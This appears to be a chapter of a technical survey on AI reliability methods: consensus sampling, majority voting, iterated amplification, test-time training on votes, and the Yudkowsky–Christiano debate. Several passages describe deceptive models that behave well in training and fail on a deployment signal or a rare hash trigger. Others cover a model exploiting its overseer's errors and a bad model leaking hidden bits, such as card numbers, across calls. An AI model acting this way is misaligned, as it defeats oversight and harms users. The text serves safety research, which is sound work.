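Short-answer questions give some idea of how often separate models share errors when a system can abstain. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had four models from different families answer questions and accepted only unanimous answers. On MATH-500, the mathematics problems used earlier to test checkers, the panel was unanimous on 85% of problems and right on 99.5% of those. Wrong answers fell from 4.4% of all problems to about 0.4%. But unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time on GPQA's science questions and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test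 of knowledge. Abstaining when the models disagreed could not remove the many errors that all four shared on those two tests.

### Long texts

Small differences between models add up over a long output. Vyas and colleagues trained two language models with 350 million weights each on separate data and compared them one token at a time. Their results correspond to a typical overlap of about 85% per token. If these per-token overlaps multiplied, a text of 100 tokens would have an overlap of about one in 7 million.

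Multiplying the overlaps for each word underestimates the overlap for the whole text, because one model may assign a higher probability to the first word and the other to the second. The two safe sources in the bit-string experiment have an overlap of 98% per bit. Multiplying over 64 bits would give 27%, but the true overlap is about 87%. It still approaches zero as the strings get longer. The last column assumes a third source that never produces the same output as the safe ones.

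| Length of string | Overlap of the safe sources | Rounds for 1% abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 87% | about 8 |
| 640 bits | 61% | about 13 |
| 6,400 bits | 11% | about 80 |
| 64,000 bits | 0.00004% | about 22 million |

More rounds also weaken the guarantee. In the last row, the risk could rise to nearly five million times that of the safe sources.

Overlap can also disappear at a single word. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) applies a related rule to each token when several models teach another. With K2.6, one of the models tested, the system abstained partway through an animal's name or just after it, where the two reference models had no continuation in common. K2.6's sampling had already discarded unlikely tokens, so even a continuation to which both models had initially assigned some probability could end up with a probability of zero.

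Kalai and colleagues consider low overlap between models the main problem for future research. Yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas leave less room for variation than essays do. For longer outputs, they suggest that large models give short hints to a small, trusted model, which then writes the answer. The outputs would share a style because the same small model would write them all. They also describe a version that multiplies the chance of accepting an output by 2ᴸ, capped at 1. This version abstains far less, but its risk bound is 2ᴸ times weaker. They report no experiments on long texts for any of these proposals.

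To run the algorithm, the builder also needs access to the probabilities, but many companies offer their models only as services that return text.

### Reliable Consensus Sampling

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, a version that never abstains. It runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected outputs. If every round fails, it takes up to s of them, choosing those that had the highest chances of acceptance. For each one, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models gave it, and it returns the output with the largest total. This is meant to stop bad models from blocking good outputs by giving them low probabilities.

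The risk bound gains a second term:

P(bad output) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ,

where ρ is the chance that this last step returns a bad output. The paper calls the second term negligible for large R. That is true only if Z isn't too small. With little overlap, (1 − Z)ᴿ stays close to 1, and the bound says almost nothing in exactly the cases where the original algorithm would have abstained.

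In the first example with R = 1, Reliable Consensus Sampling returns b whenever it draws b, because b is then the only rejected output. It therefore returns b 30% of the time, as often as a randomly chosen model would. With R = 2, it returns b 21% of the time. Model C gives b a probability of 0.9, more than any model gives g1 or g2, so the last step selects b whenever it is among the candidates. The rate keeps falling with more rounds because the algorithm reaches the last step with probability 0.5ᴿ.

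The experiments used outputs from three Qwen models to build the safe distributions and perturbed copies of them to simulate bad models. These are the results when fewer than half the models were bad:

| Result of a call | Consensus sampling | Reliable Consensus Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from a safe model | 20.4% | 82.9% |
| Answer from an unsafe model | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| No answer | 71.8% | 0% |

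The first row, which the paper presents as a large gain in safety, uses a measure that counts abstentions as failures. Reliable Consensus Sampling returned an unsafe model's answer more than twice as often as the original method did. But when it produced an answer, that answer came from a safe model 83% of the time, compared with 72% for the original. Which method is preferable depends on whether a missing answer is nearly as harmful as a bad one.

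The experiments also recorded only which model wrote each answer, not whether the answer was harmful. The original algorithm may accept an unsafe model's output because safe models would have produced it too, so the table doesn't directly measure risk.

### Repeated calls

All these bounds apply to one call. Kalai and colleagues show that a bad model has the same influence on a call as if it saw R samples from the safe models and chose one to return, or none. These R + 1 options let one answer carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits of hidden information, which is two bits with three rounds (R = 3). Each credit card number in the image experiment took 67 bits, so in the worst case 34 calls could leak a full card number.

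In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Aloni Cohen (2025) proved that the copyright guarantee has the same weakness. The guarantee limits how far a model's output on any single prompt may depart from the output of a model that never saw the protected work. Cohen constructed a model that meets this limit, however strict, but leaks a little of its training data in each reply, so a user who asks enough questions can reconstruct all of the data with probability above 99%.

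Abstentions also add up across calls. The thousand-call system needs an abstention rate of one in 100,000 calls, which takes about 110 rounds if two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2. The risk can then be up to ten times the safe models' average, so that average must be at most one in a million to keep the chance of a call going wrong to one in 100,000.

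## Repeating the step through training

Voting, checking, deliberation and consensus sampling all run several models for each answer. If iterated amplification used one of these methods at every round without retraining, the runs would multiply. Suppose a round of capability amplification splits a task into ten calls and three copies vote on each call. One round then takes 30 runs of the base policy per answer. A second round built on the first takes 30 × 30 = 900, and five rounds take about 24 million.

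Distillation stops the number of runs per answer from multiplying with each round. If 100,000 answers are enough to train the next model, each round takes 3 million runs. Five rounds take 15 million in total, and afterwards the last model answers each question in one call.

The finished system's speed matters because it may have to compete with systems built without such precautions. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for a slowdown closer to 20 times than to a million times. Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed". By that standard, a builder could use the 729 agents of a six-level nested vote to produce training examples, but not to answer users' questions.

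### When capability and reliability can both rise

A reliability step lowers the failure rate but loses some capability, while a capability step adds capability but raises the failure rate. Christiano argued that alternating the two in a loop can still improve both reliability and capability.

Suppose N capability steps more than restore the capability lost in one reliability step, where N depends on the methods but not on the failure rate ε. If each capability step multiplies ε by a constant, N steps multiply it by a larger constant. A reliability step that reduces ε to something of smaller order, such as 3ε², more than offsets any such constant once ε is small enough.

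For example, let N be 2 and let each capability step use ten calls, any of which can spoil the result. One cycle is a three-way vote among independent copies followed by two capability steps, and it changes the failure rate ε to about 100 × 3ε² = 300ε². The failure rate therefore falls if it starts below 1/300, or about 0.33%, and rises if it starts above that.

| Failure rate at the start | After 1 cycle | After 2 cycles | After 3 cycles |
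|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 22% | practically 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.003% | 0.00002% |

Christiano regarded reducing the failure rate ε to order ε² as the best case, in which two benign agents always reach the right agreement. If a lone bad agent in the three-agent scheme wins a fixed share of votes, the step only divides ε by a constant. A low starting failure rate then no longer guarantees success, which depends on how much capability each step gains or loses relative to its effect on reliability.

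Let a reliability step divide the failure rate by R and lose Δ units of capability, and let a capability step multiply the failure rate by R′ and gain Δ′ units. With b capability steps for every reliability step, the failure rate changes by a factor of R′ᵇ/R. It stays constant when

b = log R / log R′.

The net gain in capability is then bΔ′ − Δ, which is positive exactly when

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

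This is Christiano's weaker condition. If R = 10, Δ = 1, R′ = 2 and Δ′ = 0.5, then b is about 3.3, and one reliability step combined with b capability steps gains about 0.66 units of capability. Since steps come in whole numbers, a builder could take three capability steps for each reliability step. Each cycle would then cut the failure rate by a fifth and raise capability by half a unit.

The numbers from the deliberation example are less favourable. When a lone adversary wins 10% of votes, R is about 3. If capability amplification uses ten calls that must all go well, R′ is about 10, so it takes about two reliability steps to offset each capability step. The loop makes progress only if a capability step gains more than about twice what a reliability step loses.

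The four quantities also must not worsen from round to round. If harder questions reduced R from 10 to 3 in the first example, b would fall to about 1.6 and each cycle would lose about 0.2 units of capability at a constant failure rate. Christiano considered the condition quite plausible but far from certain. No unit exists for measuring Δ and Δ′, so a builder can't yet check the condition directly.

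### Floors set by people and by training

Christiano also noted that the reliability of the human and of the learning procedure limits how low ε can go. The calculation above assumes that distillation reproduces the combined system's failure rate exactly. Suppose instead that each cycle multiplies the failure rate by c and that training then adds new failures at a rate a. The rate settles at

a / (1 − c).

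With c = 0.8, as in the cycle with three capability steps, and a = 0.01%, the failure rate can't settle below 0.05%. For the thousand-call system, which needs a failure rate of one in 100,000 per call, training could add failures at a rate of no more than one in 500,000. More reliability steps lower c, but the failure rate still can't settle below a.

The person who combines the copies' answers can also cause failures. If that person makes a serious mistake on 0.1% of tasks even when every copy's reply is good, a is at least 0.1%. Several people could do the same task and vote, but voting removes only careless slips, not mistakes that most people would make.

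Rare failures are also hard to train away. If a situation comes up once in a million tasks, a training set of 100,000 answers will usually contain no example of it. Without an example, the new model's behaviour in that situation depends on how it generalises, even if the teacher would have handled it correctly.

### Students of one teacher

To vote again in the next round, a builder could train several new models on the combined system's answers. But models that learn from the same teacher, here the combined system, can copy the same errors. Khedar and colleagues consider students that each give the teacher's answer with probability φ and otherwise answer independently, with a fixed chance of being right. They prove that as φ approaches 1, the accuracy of the students' majority vote approaches the teacher's accuracy, however many students vote.

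The probability that all k students copy the teacher is φᵏ, and when they do, their vote matches the teacher's answer. The vote's accuracy therefore differs from the teacher's by at most 1 − φᵏ, which goes to zero as φ approaches 1. For five students with φ = 0.99, the difference is at most 4.9 percentage points.

In a large vote, the effect doesn't require φ to be near 1. Once φ exceeds one half, a majority of students copy the teacher on nearly every question, so the vote nearly always returns the teacher's answer. The table assumes two possible answers, a teacher who is wrong 5% of the time, and students who are also wrong 5% of the time when they don't copy, so each student's error rate is 5% in every row.

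| Chance that a student copies the teacher | Error rate, 5 students | Error rate, 101 students |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.12% | negligible |
| 30% | 1.1% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| 70% | 4.3% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Testing the students one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem. Khedar and colleagues interpret their models' growing agreement with the teacher, described earlier, as the pattern the proposition predicts. But they measured it on only ten archived runs, and agreement with a teacher doesn't measure how well several students vote.

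The proposition covers errors in a particular answer that the students copy. Random errors are less of a problem. If a teacher fails at random on 1% of attempts at any question, a student that learns this behaviour exactly will do the same, and a vote among its samples can remove those failures. But a student may instead memorise one bad answer and repeat it whenever the question comes up again. Training each student on separately sampled answers would help with this, but not with errors the teacher makes every time.

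Repeated training can also make voting less useful. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which the gain from majority voting shrank as rounds of self-training made single answers more accurate. This is partly intended, because voting is unnecessary once a model has learned to give the majority's answer directly. But it also means a builder can't count on the same R in later rounds.

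### Training on majority votes

Several research groups have trained models on their own votes, which comes close to repeating reliability amplification through distillation. In this method, called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model answers a question many times, a program treats the most common answer as correct, and training makes matching answers more likely. The updated model then votes again, and the cycle repeats many times. TTRL has no capability step, because nothing splits the questions into easier ones.

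Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that each round trains the model to be right exactly as often as a majority vote among five of its samples.

| Round | Question that starts at 60% right | Question that starts at 40% right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 68% | 32% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

If half the questions are of each kind, average accuracy stays at 50% while the copies move towards complete agreement, after which further votes have no effect.

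*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between errors in such training labels that come from taking too few votes and errors that occur because the model's most common answer is wrong. The share of questions on which that answer is wrong is the floor described earlier, and adding more training questions of the same kind doesn't lower it.

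They also trained five small models on six sets of questions and compared the accuracy of single answers before and after. These are the results of ordinary TTRL on two of the sets, with 32 votes per question.

| Model | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.7% → 62.3% | 39.5% → 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% → 70.9% | 53.6% → 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0% → 79.5% | 72.4% → 76.1% |
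| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 73.2% → 77.9% | 55.2% → 65.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.3% → 57.4% | 43.5% → collapsed |

Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 combinations of model and question set and fell in four, and training collapsed in the other three. So distilling a vote usually raises accuracy, at least for a while. When Wang and colleagues followed one model on competition problems, the model mostly learned to solve reliably the problems its initial vote could already solve, and only occasionally learned to solve others.

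Wrong majorities probably don't fully explain the worst results. If training only made each question's most common answer more common, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model would have ended near the share of questions its vote got right, which was probably well above 10.9%. Training on some questions must have damaged its answers to others.

Wang and colleagues' own method makes smaller updates when the votes are split and stores earlier unanimous answers to protect them from later reversals. It matched or beat the best of three existing methods in 24 of the 30 combinations, and it raised the same Qwen model to 45.3% on the MMLU-Pro questions. But it still collapsed on the 2025 AIME problems for two models that had started with accuracies of 0.8% and 0.3%, because their votes provided hardly any correct labels. Smaller updates on split votes also can't help when a large majority is wrong, because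 the method can't distinguish that majority from a correct one.

All the methods trained models on the questions later used to measure accuracy, but without the answers. The gains may therefore be smaller on new questions, where the next round of iterated amplification would need them.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with question difficulty. It describes the same feedback loop, in which rewarding a popular wrong answer increases its share of the next vote. Its remedy is to verify answers with a tool and give verified ones more weight. But iterated amplification is meant to move on to harder questions each round, and such tools may not exist for them.

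A checker trained on the same votes doesn't provide independent evidence. *TRUER* (2026) points out that when the majority is wrong, its answers can enter the checker's training data and reinforce the errors the checker should catch. It freezes its checker before the model starts adapting to new questions. This stops the two from drifting together, although a frozen checker may become less accurate as the model's answers change.

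These experiments use short answers that a program can count. They don't test whether a model could learn when the training target is a plan negotiated through deliberation.

### Training by reward instead of imitation

A model trained by imitation may copy an overseer's failures, but one trained by reward learns from the average, which is why Christiano thought that reward alone already gave some protection. Let r(a) be the reward that a sound overseer would give an action, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the overseer fails with probability η and then gives some other reward f(a), the average reward is

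(1 − η) r(a) + η f(a).

The action with the highest average reward can be worse than the truly best action by at most η/(1 − η), or about 0.01 when η = 1%. In effect, training takes a vote over many of the overseer's judgements.

This works only if the overseer rarely misjudges any given action. If it always misjudges the same 1% of actions and gives them the full reward of 1, training steers the model towards those actions. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 analysis by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues more generally that when a model is trained on an overseer's feedback, exploiting the overseer's errors is part of the training objective.

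Averaging can also hide rare disasters, even from a perfect overseer. A risky action that earns zero in the 1% of cases where it causes a disaster and 0.92 otherwise averages 0.911, which is higher than a safe action that always earns 0.90. This scale scores a disaster only slightly below a failed task. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes low-stakes settings, where good average performance is enough, from high-stakes ones, where a single action can be catastrophic. Christiano's remark applies mainly to low-stakes settings.

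Real training also doesn't maximise reward exactly, as Christiano acknowledged. With the usual penalty for moving away from the base policy, at β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.98 cuts the odds of a terrible action relative to a good one by a factor of about 18,000. The terrible action still has a small probability, which later capability steps can multiply.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Everything so far assumes that capability amplification only multiplies failures that already exist, so if ε were zero, the group would never fail. Yudkowsky objected that a system built from aligned parts, meaning parts that want what their users want, might not be aligned itself. He imagined good people carrying out the steps of a computer program by hand. If none of them understands the program, their goodness has no influence on what it does.

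His test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that relies on calculus. He asked how agents that each live for one day and can learn only algebra in that time could invent it together. He suspected they could do it only by mechanically running a more intelligent program that none of them understood. In that case, the agents' values would no longer constrain the result.

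Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out a process that isn't aligned. He replied that misalignment comes from specific kinds of optimisation, such as a search for whatever earns approval. He planned to start with weak agents that avoid these kinds of optimisation, combine the agents without introducing them, and repeat. Whether this is possible depends on how much difficult thinking people can divide into pieces the agents understand. He wanted to settle the question with experiments on simple tasks.

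If Yudkowsky is right, a capability step adds failures even when every copy is benign. Voting among several groups of copies wouldn't remove these failures if the groups all follow the same procedure and fail for the same reason.

Yudkowsky also questioned where better answers would come from. He described a Go-playing network whose moves improve somewhat when it runs longer. Repeatedly training a new network to predict the result of the previous one's longer run can't improve play forever, because the network gets no outside information about whether its moves win. Training on majority votes has the same limit. Christiano conceded that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but expected people to reach good enough answers eventually.

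Yudkowsky also objected to the distillation step. He accepted that an exact imitation of a good person would be as good as the person, and this part of the scheme interested him most. But he thought exact imitation would require an extremely powerful AI, which would already be dangerous. The safety of an inexact imitation depends on the kind of error it makes. A model that behaves exactly like a slightly less intelligent Christiano would probably be safe, but one that people merely can't tell apart from him could do any harm that people can't detect.

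His example was a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also manipulates a computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. Tests can easily confirm that the program solves the cube, but confirming that it does nothing else is much harder. The problem also compounds, since each model would inexactly imitate a system made of earlier inexact imitations.

Christiano didn't expect exact imitation either. He relied on two other methods. A more capable overseer with access to a model's internal workings would look for hidden side effects in its actions, and special training would prevent rare but terrible failures. With both in place, he thought, inexact imitators could make many mistakes without becoming dangerous. He would largely give up hope if he became convinced that either method was impossible.

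Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed a different kind of ensemble. In Yudkowsky's account, a builder trains a million models to predict a person's behaviour, with enough variety among them that at least one predicts faithfully. Wherever the predictions differ, the builder asks the real person and discards the models that were wrong. Yudkowsky estimated that catching one carefully deceptive model could take 14 million samples, each a full day of a person's thinking. Christiano guessed that a small fixed number of samples per deceptive model would be enough.

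He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and had considered training one network to replace the whole ensemble. By 2018 he had become "quite pessimistic" about that idea and saw more promise in verification and transparency.

### Training for the worst case

Christiano saw three main ways to improve a model's worst-case behaviour: adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the model fail and trains on them; verification, which tries to prove that it can't fail; and transparency, which inspects its internal workings. If one of them made every trained model benign on every input, ε would be zero and reliability amplification would be unnecessary.

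Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested adversarial training on an artificial problem in 2022. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and was meant to write the next one without ever introducing a new injury. A classifier scored each proposed sentence, and the system kept sampling until the classifier accepted one. Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but fooled the classifier, using its changing score as a guide. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, rewrote successful attacks to produce more. The team then trained the classifier on the attacks.

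In Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". Adversarial training did not measurably change the failure rate on ordinary stories. It made the classifier somewhat harder to fool with the kinds of attack used in training, but other attacks probably still worked. A strict classifier did improve safety without much loss in the quality of the stories.

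Ziegler described two ways a deceptive model could pass training and fail later. It could wait for a clear sign that it was in real use, or it could fail at random so rarely that training would probably never catch it. Voting among copies can remove the random failures, which come from bad samples, but not the failures triggered by a sign, which come from bad inputs that adversarial training is meant to find.

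Adversarial training can succeed only if the adversary finds the sign that triggers the misbehaviour. Filan recalled an example from the 2022 work in which a model misbehaves only when a standard hash function turns its input into a number that starts with 80 zero bits. About one input in 10²⁴ qualifies, so trial and error won't find one. Someone who can interpret the model's weights could recognise the trigger, which is why transparency might make adversarial training much stronger.

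Adding a penalty for unacceptable behaviour to the training objective is weaker because, according to *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, it guarantees acceptable behaviour only on average and only on inputs like those in training. The models with keyword-triggered misalignment described earlier illustrate this limitation.

More capable models may not solve the problem by themselves. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes that even programs like AlphaZero, which play board games better than any person, are highly vulnerable to adversarial attack. It argues that worst-case robustness may keep lagging behind average ability.

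If adversarial training succeeded only partly, combining it with voting would work better than either alone. Suppose a model fails on 1% of attempts, half of them because of particular inputs and half because of unlucky random draws. Adversarial training that removed nine tenths of the input-specific failures would bring the rate to 0.55%. A three-way vote would remove nearly all of the random failures but leave a rate of about 0.5%. With both, about 0.05% would remain, nearly all of it on inputs the adversary had missed.
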